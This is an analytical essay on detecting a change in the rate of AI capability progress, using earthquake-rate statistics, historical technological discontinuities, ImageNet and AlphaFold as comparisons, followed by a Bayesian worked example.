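Some commentators think the faster trend will not last. Their argument is about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers used little of it on language models before 2024, so they could increase it quickly at modest cost. Once it takes up a large part of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget.

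For example, suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of a computing budget that grows fivefold each year, and reaches half of that budget two years later. The computation used for it has then grown 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, it can grow little faster than the budget itself, which grows fivefold a year. On this view, the slope should return to roughly its old value in 2026 or 2027, while the gains already made would remain. A chart of the whole decade would show something like a level shift spread over two or three years.

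The frontier scores up to June 2026 show no such slowdown. The ECI rose at 14.8 points a year over the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at 14.9 over the next ten months, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. But if progress is a random walk, the standard error of the difference between these rates is about 7 points a year, so the underlying rate could already have fallen back to 8.

*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) claimed that progress was already levelling off. It fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons, measured in hours, and placed recent models on the nearly straight middle part, where monthly gains stop growing. Later models did not follow that curve. The record horizon rose by 3.3 hours between April and November 2025, then by about 12 hours in the five months to April 2026. The 12-hour figure is imprecise, but the gains were clearly still growing.

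The choice of curve affects forecasts much more than it affects the fit to past data. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that four curves, including one that eventually levels off, fit the time horizons equally well. The horizon reaches 125 years of work between June 2031 and October 2033 if the doubling time stays constant, and between July 2028 and March 2032 if it shortens.

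## Earthquakes as a check on tests for a changed rate

Between 2004 and 2011, an unusual number of very large earthquakes struck worldwide. From 2009, small earthquakes became far more common in the central United States. In both cases, seismologists had to decide whether the underlying rate had risen or chance had produced a few years with more earthquakes. Later records have largely established that the rate of small earthquakes rose in the central United States, but the worldwide rate of very large ones did not.

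### The Gutenberg–Richter law

Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude M follows

log₁₀ N = a − bM.

The constant a reflects how active a region is. The constant b is usually close to 1, so each one-point increase in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. The worldwide counts for 2000 to 2021 in the US Geological Survey's *Lists, Maps, and Statistics* add up to 3,351 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, 330 of magnitude 7 or more, and 27 of magnitude 8 or more.

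Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, and each step up means about 32 times (10^1.5) as much energy. If earthquakes become 10^b times rarer with each step, their energy follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of b/1.5. When b is 1, they become ten times rarer with each step and the tail index is two-thirds. Earthquakes are therefore heavy-tailed in energy but thin-tailed in magnitude. METR's time horizons can likewise be heavy-tailed when measured in hours but thin-tailed when measured in doublings.

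### The great earthquakes of 2004 to 2011

In December 2004, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Sumatra ended almost 40 years without one of magnitude 8.5 or more anywhere in the world. Chile had a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in February 2010, and the Tohoku earthquake in Japan reached 9.0 in March 2011. A similar cluster occurred between 1952 and 1964, in Kamchatka, Chile and Alaska.

Charles Bufe and David Perkins argued that such clusters were not random. They calculated that if large earthquakes occurred at random times, there would be only a 0.2 percent chance of seven of the nine largest up to 2001 falling within 14.5 years of one another. According to Live Science's *Are We in an Age of Great Earthquakes?*, Bufe suggested that seismic waves from one great earthquake might weaken distant faults that were already close to failure. He estimated a more than 50 percent chance of another magnitude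 9 earthquake in the next decade or so.

Michael (2011), in *Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes*, tested the apparent clustering against the hypothesis that earthquakes strike independently and at a constant rate, apart from local aftershocks. His conference abstract, *The Recent Rate of Great Earthquakes*, describes three kinds of test. He checked whether earthquakes became more frequent worldwide in the months and years after a great one, whether the gaps between earthquakes had the distribution and order expected by chance, and whether the energy released was unusually concentrated in two periods. After he removed aftershocks, no test rejected a constant rate.

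Shearer and Stark (2012), in *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased*, reached the same conclusion with other statistics. They used earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more from 1900 to August 2011, and removed any that followed a larger one within three years and 1,000 kilometres. This broad definition of an aftershock cut the catalogue from 1,756 earthquakes to 759, but they wanted to know only whether distant earthquakes were linked.

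They then applied three tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measured how far the dates departed from an even spread. For the other two, they divided the period into 100 equal windows. The dispersion test checked whether the number of earthquakes varied too much between windows. The multinomial test compared how many windows had no earthquakes, one, two and so on with the numbers expected at a constant rate. The p-values came from 100,000 simulated catalogues.

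| Minimum magnitude | Earthquakes | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Dispersion | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 759 | 0.075 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 7.5 | 330 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 8.0 | 75 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

Removing aftershocks matters most at the lowest threshold. With aftershocks included, the first two tests gave p-values near zero for magnitude 7 and above. AI releases have something like aftershocks too. GPT-5 Pro followed GPT-5 by two months and was a version of the same model, so an analyst who counts them as two independent records will overestimate the clustering.

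### Choosing a test after seeing the cluster

Shearer and Stark also estimated how often a constant rate would produce the specific patterns that had attracted attention.

| Pattern | Chance at a constant rate |
|---|---|
| Nine of 75 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more within 2,269 days | 85% |
| Three of 16 earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 or more within 2,266 days | 97% |
| Three of six earthquakes of magnitude 8.8 or more within 2,266 days | 14% |
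| About 40 years with no earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or more | 1.3% |

Raising the threshold from 8.5 to 8.8, the magnitude of the Chilean earthquake, lowers the probability for the same three earthquakes from 97 to 14 percent. The long quiet period looks more unusual than the cluster that ended it, but people noticed it only in hindsight. Bufe and Perkins had also analysed this quiet period, using a threshold of 8.4. Their catalogue contained three earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 during those years, so a slightly lower threshold would have interrupted the quiet period.

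To measure the effect of such choices, Shearer and Stark simulated 1,000 catalogues with a constant rate. In each one, they tried eleven magnitude thresholds and clusters of two to fifteen earthquakes, then picked the most surprising cluster. Its nominal p-value was below 0.05 in 74 percent of the catalogues and below 0.01 in 30 percent. An analyst who searches this freely will therefore usually find a "significant" cluster even when the rate is constant.

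In *Recurrence Statistics of Great Earthquakes*, Ben-Naim, Daub and Johnson (2013) measured how much the gaps between earthquakes varied and found stronger evidence of clustering at one magnitude threshold. At most thresholds the variation was ordinary for a random sequence, but at magnitude 8.5 only about one random sequence in 300 varied as much as the real one. They still did not conclude that great earthquakes cluster. The result came from the single long gap, and it weakened when they allowed for errors in the magnitudes.

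Even small systematic errors in magnitude can look like a change in the rate of earthquakes. Shearer and Stark calculate that if seismologists began to overestimate every magnitude by 0.1, the apparent rate of earthquakes above a fixed threshold would rise by 25 percent, assuming a b-value of 1. *Are megaquakes clustered?* (Daub, Ben-Naim and colleagues, 2012) reports clustering just above magnitude 7 that lasted for years. It arose because the catalogue contains about 20 percent more earthquakes in the first half of the period, when magnitudes were less certain and perhaps too high. Revisions to the ECI could create the same kind of false break in a series of AI models.

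But these tests could easily have missed real clustering. In *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*, Dimer de Oliveira (2012) simulated 110-year catalogues with an average of three 15-year busy periods per century. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the gaps between earthquakes rejected a constant rate only about 40 percent of the time, and a test on the number of earthquakes in each period did so only about 20 percent of the time. The best test detected the clustering 70 to 80 percent of the time, but it needed a good estimate of the long-term rate.

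The case for a constant rate therefore also relied on other evidence. Shearer and Stark point out that earthquakes between magnitude 7 and 8 were about as common as usual, whereas ordinary triggering produces many more small earthquakes than large ones. They also knew of no plausible mechanism linking great earthquakes on opposite sides of the world.

### The years since 2011

Three years later, the rate of great earthquakes still looked high. Lay (2014), in *A Global Surge of Great Earthquakes from 2004-2014 and Implications for Cascadia*, counted 18 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more since December 2004, or 1.8 a year, compared with 0.68 a year from 1900 to mid-2004. He noted that nobody had shown a causal link across the whole surge, although great earthquakes did cluster within regions.

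These figures can be tested against earthquakes that happened after he published them. USGS lists seven such earthquakes from 2015 to 2021. QuakeScan's *Great Earthquakes (M8.0-plus)* shows no more until July 2025, when one struck Kamchatka. That makes eight from 2015 to 2025, or 0.73 a year, almost exactly the old rate. If the rate had stayed at 1.8, the chance of eight or fewer would have been about 0.2 percent.

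The largest earthquakes also became rarer. Ben-Naim and colleagues had calculated that three more earthquakes above magnitude 8.5 within a decade would strengthen their result from one in 300 to about one in 560, and that nine more would strengthen it to one in 11,000. None occurred between April 2012 and the end of 2023, according to NOAA (2024), the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

So the rate did not rise permanently, although a temporary surge that has since ended would also fit these counts. Bufe's forecast, which gave a just over 50 percent chance of another magnitude 9 earthquake within a decade, is less informative. None has occurred since Tohoku, but a constant rate based on the five since 1900 gives a 36 percent chance of at least one in a decade. The two probabilities are too close for the outcome of a single decade to distinguish between them.

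### Earthquakes caused by wastewater

Earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in the central and eastern United States averaged 21 a year from 1967 to 2000. Ellsworth (2013), in *Injection-Induced Earthquakes*, reports more than 300 from 2010 to 2012, including 188 in 2011 alone. At the old rate, the expected number in three years would be about 64, with a standard deviation of 8 if the earthquakes were independent.

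Better detection could not explain the rise. Earthquake catalogues grow as seismologists install more instruments, according to USGS's *Why are we having so many (or so few) earthquakes?*, but Ellsworth notes that the network had for decades been very unlikely to miss an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more in this region.

Aftershocks were a more serious alternative, because one unusual earthquake can set off dozens of others. Llenos and Michael (2013), in *Modeling Earthquake Rate Changes in Oklahoma and Arkansas*, allowed for them with a model in which the expected rate at time t is

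λ(t) = μ + Σ K e^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p.

μ is the background rate of independent earthquakes. The sum adds the aftershocks of every earlier earthquake, which had magnitude Mᵢ and happened at time tᵢ. K sets the number of aftershocks, α sets how quickly that number rises with magnitude, and c and p set how the aftershock rate falls over time. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue.

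Oklahoma had 40 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more from 1975 to 2008. The model fitted to those years predicted three for 2009 to November 2011, but there were 100. In simulations with the constants from that fit, the chance of even 15 was less than 0.1 percent. Models fitted separately to the years before and after the break described both periods well. The best fit required both a higher background rate and more aftershocks per earthquake.

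One of Llenos and Michael's tests missed this large change. They fitted a single model to the whole period and adjusted the gaps between earthquakes for the model's predicted rate. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the adjusted gaps gave a p-value of 0.98, because most of the earthquakes came after the break and so dominated the overall distribution of gaps. A runs test, which checks whether long and short gaps are mixed at random, detected the change with a p-value of 0.0009. An analyst looking for a changed rate should therefore use at least one test that takes account of the order of events.

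Seismologists already had a likely cause. In the 1960s, fluid pumped into a deep well near Denver had set off earthquakes. Oil and gas companies now dispose of large volumes of salty wastewater in a similar way. A fault stays locked, Ellsworth explains, as long as the stress pushing it sideways is below

f(σ − P),

where f is the coefficient of friction (0.6 to 1.0 for most rocks), σ is the stress pressing the two sides together and P is the pressure of the fluid between them. Pumping in water raises P, so the fault can slip under stress that it previously withstood. Hydraulic fracturing itself caused few noticeable earthquakes, and most disposal wells caused none.

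Seismologists cannot tell from the seismic waves whether an earthquake was natural or man-made, so they have to look at the pattern across many earthquakes. Weingarten, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *High-rate injection is associated with the increase in U.S. mid-continent seismicity*, compared earthquakes with a database of injection wells. They found that the whole increase in mid-continent earthquakes was associated with the wells, and that wells injecting more than 300,000 barrels a month were much more likely than others to have earthquakes nearby.

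The rate also fell when injection did. In central Arkansas, operators began injecting in April 2009 and stopped in 2011 because of the earthquakes. USGS counts these earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more by state:

| State | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 15 | 44 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Oklahoma | 41 | 63 | 34 | 103 | 585 | 888 |

Arkansas alone would not be conclusive, because the same area had swarms in 1982 and 2001 that died down on their own. Oklahoma is a better test because it had been quiet for decades. Its earthquake count nearly halved in 2012, so a forecaster might have concluded that the episode was ending, but by 2015 the count was 26 times its 2012 level. State regulators restricted injection from January 2016, and the number of earthquakes fell. *Hydromechanical earthquake nucleation model forecasts onset, peak, and falling rates*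 (2019) presents a physical model of 902 disposal wells in Oklahoma and Kansas that reproduces when the earthquakes began and peaked, and their decline after companies injected less.

### Why the second change was easier to confirm

The Oklahoma increase was about thirtyfold and soon produced 100 earthquakes, whereas the evidence for a worldwide change at magnitude 8.5 and above rested on three earthquakes once aftershocks were excluded. A modest change would have been hard to detect even in Oklahoma. If the old rate of 1.2 a year had doubled, the typical count would have taken more than three years to become significant at the 5 percent level, even without aftershocks.

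Smaller, more frequent events can help show whether a rate has changed. The lack of extra magnitude 7 earthquakes was evidence against a worldwide change, and AI forecasters can make a similar check by looking at models that set no records. If research has sped up throughout the industry, cheaper models and models from companies behind the frontier should also be improving faster. This check would miss a speed-up confined to the leading companies.

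The known mechanism, wastewater injection, also predicted where Oklahoma's extra earthquakes should occur, so the increase was unlikely to be a chance pattern found by searching through many. Reducing injection then tested the explanation directly. AI forecasters seldom get such an experiment, since companies are unlikely to stop using AI in their research just to see whether progress slows. The closest substitute would be a case where a company lost much of its computing power or its AI research tools for some other reason. Any effect might be delayed, as in Oklahoma, where pressure spread slowly through the rock.

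### Are the largest earthquakes on a fault dragon-kings?

The Gutenberg–Richter law describes large regions well, but seismologists disagree about whether it holds for the largest earthquakes on a single fault. In 1984, David Schwartz and Kevin Coppersmith proposed the characteristic-earthquake model, based on studies of the Wasatch fault in Utah and the San Andreas fault in California. Geologists had dug trenches across faults and found that successive prehistoric earthquakes had moved the ground by similar amounts. Schwartz and Coppersmith inferred that a fault tends to produce large earthquakes of roughly the same size, and more often than the rate of its small earthquakes would suggest.

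Such earthquakes would be dragon-kings if ruptures of a whole fault had their own mechanism. Sornette and Ouillon describe simulations of blocks joined by springs and pulled across a rough surface. The blocks slip in groups, and the sizes of most slips follow a power law. When the springs are stiff enough, the blocks tend to synchronise, and all of them slip together far more often than the power law predicts.

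Showing the same for a real fault is difficult. Suppose a fault has had 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in 50 years. With b at 1, it should produce one of magnitude 7 or more every 500 years. If trenches show one every 180 years, the large earthquakes appear to be almost three times too common. But the standard error of b, like that of the Hill estimator, is about the estimate divided by √n, which is 0.1 here. With b at 0.85, extrapolating from the small earthquakes would also give a large one about every 180 years.

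Yan Kagan, David Jackson and Robert Geller argued in 2012 that seismologists should abandon the characteristic model, because forecasts based on it had failed when tested on later earthquakes. Kagan had argued in 1993 that statistical bias could explain the apparent surplus of large earthquakes. For example, if seismologists draw each fault segment's boundaries around a known great earthquake, almost every segment will contain an unusually large event.

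Defenders rely on the geological record. In 1994, Steven Wesnousky compared trench and slip data with about 50 years of recorded earthquakes on five faults in southern California. Four seemed to have had more large earthquakes than the Gutenberg–Richter law predicts. The San Jacinto fault as a whole followed the law, but its individual segments did not, so the law may result from combining segments that each produce earthquakes of a characteristic size. Wesnousky accepted that 50 years was too short to rule out the law over a fault's full cycle. In 2015, Morgan Page and Karen Felzer concluded that earthquakes on the southern San Andreas, one of his four exceptions, were consistent with the law.

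The best-known forecast of this kind was for Parkfield, California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck every 22 years on average between 1857 and 1966. In 1985 seismologists gave a 95 percent chance of another by 1993. An earthquake of the predicted size came in 2004, more than a decade late.

The July 2025 Kamchatka earthquake was the sixth largest ever recorded by instruments, according to *Rapid characterization of the 2025 Mw 8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake* (2026). Its rupture zone roughly coincided with that of the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 1952, as *The July 29, 2025 Kamchatka Earthquake, MW 8.9* reports from regional data. That fits the idea that a fault repeats its largest earthquakes, although the 2025 earthquake, at magnitude 8.8, released only about half as much energy as the 1952 one. It also came much sooner than scientists had expected, according to Andrews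 (2025) in *Scientists didn't expect the 8.8 magnitude Russian megaquake for many more years*. The Gutenberg–Richter law also allows great earthquakes to recur on an active plate boundary, so one repetition is not enough to choose between the two models. Testing either model on a single fault would take a record of many such earthquakes, which would span thousands of years if they came a century or more apart.

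## Adding the history of technology and evidence of cause

In Oklahoma, a known cause helped seismologists interpret the earthquake counts. An analyst of AI progress can also look beyond the scores, at how often other technologies have sped up and at what produced the jump. Bayes' rule combines such evidence with the result of a statistical test:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two explanations before the evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the prior odds of a regime change are 1 to 20, and a jump is four times as probable with a regime change as without one. After a jump, the odds rise to 4 to 20, a probability of 17 percent.

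### Large jumps in other technologies

One source for the prior is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded to 38 technological trends by 2020. It measures a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early the new record came:

(gain ÷ earlier rate of progress) − years since the last record.

For example, Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, notes that the record span for suspension bridges grew by 3.8 metres a year between 1826 and 1929. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, equal to about 130 years of growth at the earlier rate.

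AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least a century ahead of the previous trend, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. Ten events met both conditions.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
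| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
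| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Such jumps occurred in 32 percent of the trends. On average, they made up 1.4 percent of a trend's data points and 14 percent of its total progress.

These thresholds are far too high for AI. At 15 ECI points a year, even ten years of progress would be 150 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, released near the start of the best-documented speed-up in AI, was only about two years ahead of the frontier's earlier rate of 3 points a year. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often jumps of that size occur, but it provides some about what tends to follow a jump.

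### What followed the jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace concludes that a discontinuity greatly raises the chance of further fast progress, but warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking.

A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs the reverse figure, the share of jumps that were followed by a faster trend. Of the 20 trends with a discontinuity of any size, 14 (70 percent) also changed pace at one. But those trends contained 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. If each of the 14 trends changed pace at only one discontinuity, the share is 16 percent.

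The measurement method also creates part of the association. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers generally recognised a faster trend only from its third point. They compared the first two points with the old, slower rate, so a change of pace tends to show up as one or two discontinuities.

Faster progress followed some of the individual jumps but not others. YBCO raised the record superconducting temperature from about 30 to over 90 kelvin, related materials reached about 125 kelvin by 1988, and the long-run rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The *Great Eastern* was a one-off, and some forty years seem to have passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Pyramid of Djoser began a century of rapid growth in which Egyptians built four successively taller pyramids, but nobody built anything taller than the last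 of them for nearly four thousand years.

A trend can also speed up without a discontinuity. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 after them, but no record was more than ten years ahead of the average rate across all records.

### Why the base rate is uncertain

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, partly by offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and then favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump. Its researchers therefore treat the frequencies they found as a loose upper bound. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about four of the 12 (8 percent of the 50) would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust.

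Whether a technology shows a discontinuity also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per weight, but not clearly an improvement in explosive power per dollar. The researchers found 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of products, such as a ship's size, and only 0.3 for measures of how well a product did its main job. The ECI seems closer to the second group, although that group had just six trends.

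Assuming a different curve for the past trend can remove a jump. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

### AlexNet and the years after it

Machine learning offers closer comparisons. From 2010, teams in the annual ImageNet contest wrote programs to label photographs using 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto, won in 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the winning error rates up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the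 later ones.

| Year | Winning error | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | −9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | −36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | −29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | −43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | −47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | −37% over two years |

The later trend was clearly faster. The error fell by about a third a year from 2012 to 2017, compared with 9 percent in the only earlier year on record. Each annual improvement up to 2015 was also larger than the 2.4 percentage points of 2011. A level shift in 2012, followed by progress at the old percentage rate, would have left the error at about 14 percent in 2014, twice the actual figure.

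Yet AlexNet's jump was small by the standards of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the earlier trend using raw error rates, four using their logarithm and six using their reciprocal. The new method mattered more than the size of the jump. The 2012 runner-up, with an error rate of 26.2 percent, did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the older methods had stalled. By 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep networks like AlexNet. The 2013 contest also attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, so extra effort probably explains some of the later progress.

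### AlphaFold 2 and the ceiling

What happened after AlphaFold 2 was quite different. CASP is a contest held every two years in which teams predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences before the measured structures are public. The standard score runs from 0 to 100. A score of around 50 means the overall shape is right, and a score above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

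*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes a near standstill from the fifth contest to the twelfth. In 2018, the best scores on hard proteins rose from about 40 to over 60. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 across all proteins. It usually scored above 80 on the hardest ones, where its closest rivals were below 60.

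Two large gains in a row, which might suggest a lasting change of pace, were followed by only a small improvement for single proteins by 2022 and almost none by 2024, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). Most predictions were already as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows, so we can no longer tell from this score whether the underlying methods are improving faster.

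Related tasks had more room for improvement. AlphaFold methods brought a huge gain on complexes of several proteins in 2022, but the next contest brought much less. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the best score on ordinary complexes rose from 0.55 to 0.59 out of 1. For RNA, deep learning still did no better than traditional methods in 2024, probably because it had far fewer known structures to learn from. So AlphaFold 2 brought large gains on single proteins and complexes, but there is no sign of a lasting faster trend on either.

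### Is progress in AI lumpy?

Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether AI advances in a few big steps or many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects many small steps, spread across many organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks one project could find a few powerful ideas and pull far ahead of the others.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero, a new program for the board game Go, as evidence for his side of the debate. The program surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. It had a simpler design than its predecessor, used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and came from a single laboratory.

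Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one large gain should barely change anyone's estimate of how gains are distributed, just as one big earthquake barely changes the estimated distribution of earthquakes. Two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence. Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution is nearly the same in most fields. If AI research were unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations.

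The earthquake comparison assumes that we know the distribution well. Seismologists can estimate theirs from thousands of earthquakes, but the example above has only ten jumps, and including the largest lowered the estimated tail index from 2.07 to 1.5. With so little data, one large jump should change the estimate considerably. The citation test has a different weakness, which Hanson acknowledged. If citations depend on how a paper ranks within its field rather than on the size of its advance, every field will have the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress is.

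Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues for gradual progress on different grounds. It is usually easier to build a worse version of a technology first, and a slightly worse version has almost as much effect. The first very powerful AI should therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems have already transformed. He accepts that nuclear weapons are a major exception.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one forecast on which they disagreed, and published it in early 2022 as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. A gold medal would therefore roughly double the weight of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Without one, the relative weight of Christiano's view would rise by a factor of only 0.92/0.84,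 or about 1.1.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced gold-level results. Readers of the original post disagreed over whether these results met the bet's exact terms, but the results clearly favour Yudkowsky's forecast. They are weaker evidence about lumpiness, because rapid but steady progress could have produced the same results. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) also points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

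Other evidence favours the gradual view. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's incidental predictions from their original debate and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. No company has stayed far ahead on the ECI for long. The two largest jumps, by o1-mini and o1, came in a row, which is roughly the pattern Hanson said would be stronger evidence of lumpiness. But both models came from the same advance, and Google took the record 200 days after o1-mini appeared.

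### What the cause can tell an analyst

Finding a new method behind a jump makes an artefact or a lucky draw less likely, but a new method can produce either a one-off or a regime change. It is more useful to ask whether the method leaves room for further gains. Deep networks did on ImageNet, where later teams built better and larger ones. AlphaFold 2 also had a new design, in which one network learned the whole path from sequence to structure, but after one contest its test had little room left for improvement.

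Similar jumps at several laboratories are evidence against a quirk of one developer's training or testing. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that the two companies used somewhat different approaches at the Olympiad, which makes a shared trick less likely. But the test itself can also produce identical scores. Both models solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth, which Epoch AI considered much harder than anything an AI system had solved, so models of quite different ability could have received the same score.

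Testing for gains on tasks that nobody tuned for helps to rule out artefacts. During the 2020 CASP contest, one assessor wondered whether the then-anonymous team behind AlphaFold 2 was cheating. Lupas and colleagues had data on a protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost a decade, so no one could have looked up the answer. They solved it readily with AlphaFold 2's prediction. This showed that the gain was real, but not how fast later gains would come.

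Extra resources can explain a jump without any change in the underlying process. Suppose computing budgets grow fivefold a year while scores rise by 15 points a year. If computing power accounts for all of this progress, a model trained with 1.9 times the expected budget should score six points above the trend (5^0.4 = 1.9). If it accounts for only half, the same gain takes 3.6 times the expected budget. Such a jump counts as a one-off unless budgets keep growing at the higher rate. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Grace lists that sudden spending among the possible reasons for the jump in explosives.

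The jump in 1957, when missiles replaced aircraft as the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic, may also have had warning signs. Grace argues that a careful observer could have predicted it. Rockets had been improving faster than aircraft, and a ballistic missile needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross at all, so the record had to jump once rockets could make the crossing. For AI, the equivalent warning would be a new type of model that is still behind the frontier but improving faster than the leading type. If it overtakes the leading type, the frontier will improve at the new type's faster rate, at least for a while.

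### A worked example

Suppose the frontier's jumps have had a median of one point, and a new model gains ten. Fresh tests have ruled out an artefact. The analyst compares a regime change, in which every jump from this one on is twice as large as it would have been, with no lasting change. The second possibility includes both ordinary draws and one-offs, and for simplicity the calculation treats a one-off as an ordinary draw. Jump sizes follow the heavy-tailed generalised Pareto distribution from earlier,

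P(X > x) = (1 + x/s)^(−α),

with α = 1.5. A median of one point then requires s = 1.70.

AI Impacts found 14 large, robust discontinuities, which made up about 1.4 percent of data points, and sharp changes of pace in 15 trends. As a rough guess, the prior probability that a new record begins a new pace is therefore 1.5 percent, or odds of about 1 to 66.

**The size of the jump.** Doubling every jump doubles s. Dividing the new probability density at x by the old one gives the likelihood ratio

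½ × [(1 + x/s) / (1 + x/(2s))]^(α+1).

For a ten-point jump this is 2.0, which raises the probability of a regime change to 3 percent.

The next two models gain three and four points. The same formula gives ratios of 1.3 and 1.5, or 1.9 combined, which raises the probability to 5.6 percent.

Researchers trace the jump to a new training method whose results keep improving as developers use more computation. The analyst puts the chance of such a finding at 60 percent if there was a regime change and 20 percent otherwise. This ratio of 3 raises the probability of a regime change to 15 percent.

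The table shows the same calculation for other tails, each with a median of one point. It also shows results for a prior of 6 percent, based on the one well-documented speed-up among the 17 ECI jumps.

| Tail of jump sizes | Ratio from the jump | Ratio from two later models | Final probability, prior 1.5% | Final probability, prior 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 10% | 32% |
| α = 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 15% | 42% |
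| α = 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 21% | 52% |
| Exponential | 16 | 2.8 | 67% | 89% |

The 95 percent interval for the tail index in the earlier ten-jump example runs from 0.7 to 2.6. Over that range the final probability only about doubles, and the choice of prior matters more. Switching to an exponential tail has a much larger effect, because it makes a ten-point jump 16 times as probable with a regime change as without one.

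With a heavy tail, even a far larger jump would raise the ratio only slightly. At α = 1.5, a 20-point jump would raise it from 2.0 to 2.3, and no jump could raise it above 2^α, or about 2.8. With an exponential tail, a 20-point jump would give a ratio of 512.

Later models also add evidence slowly if the analyst looks only at the size of each jump. If jumps really have doubled in size and α = 1.5, each new one multiplies the odds of a regime change by about 1.11 on average. A tenfold increase in the odds then takes about 22 releases, or three years at the recent pace. With an exponential distribution, it takes about eight releases.

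The ratio for the cause is the least certain number in the calculation because it comes from judgement. With α = 1.5 and the lower prior, a ratio of 1 would leave the probability at 5.6 percent, and a ratio of 10 would raise it to 37 percent. People look harder for the cause of a big jump than of a small one, and they can usually find something new in any leading model, so finding a plausible cause should get a ratio close to 1. An analyst should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the only reason to think the method has room for further gains is that the next two models did well, the ratio for those models already includes that evidence.

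## The Claude Mythos Preview jump of April 2026 and what followed

In April 2026, analysts had evidence from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was far above Anthropic's trend line. By November, they also had evidence from its successors and an outside assessment that drew on unreleased models.

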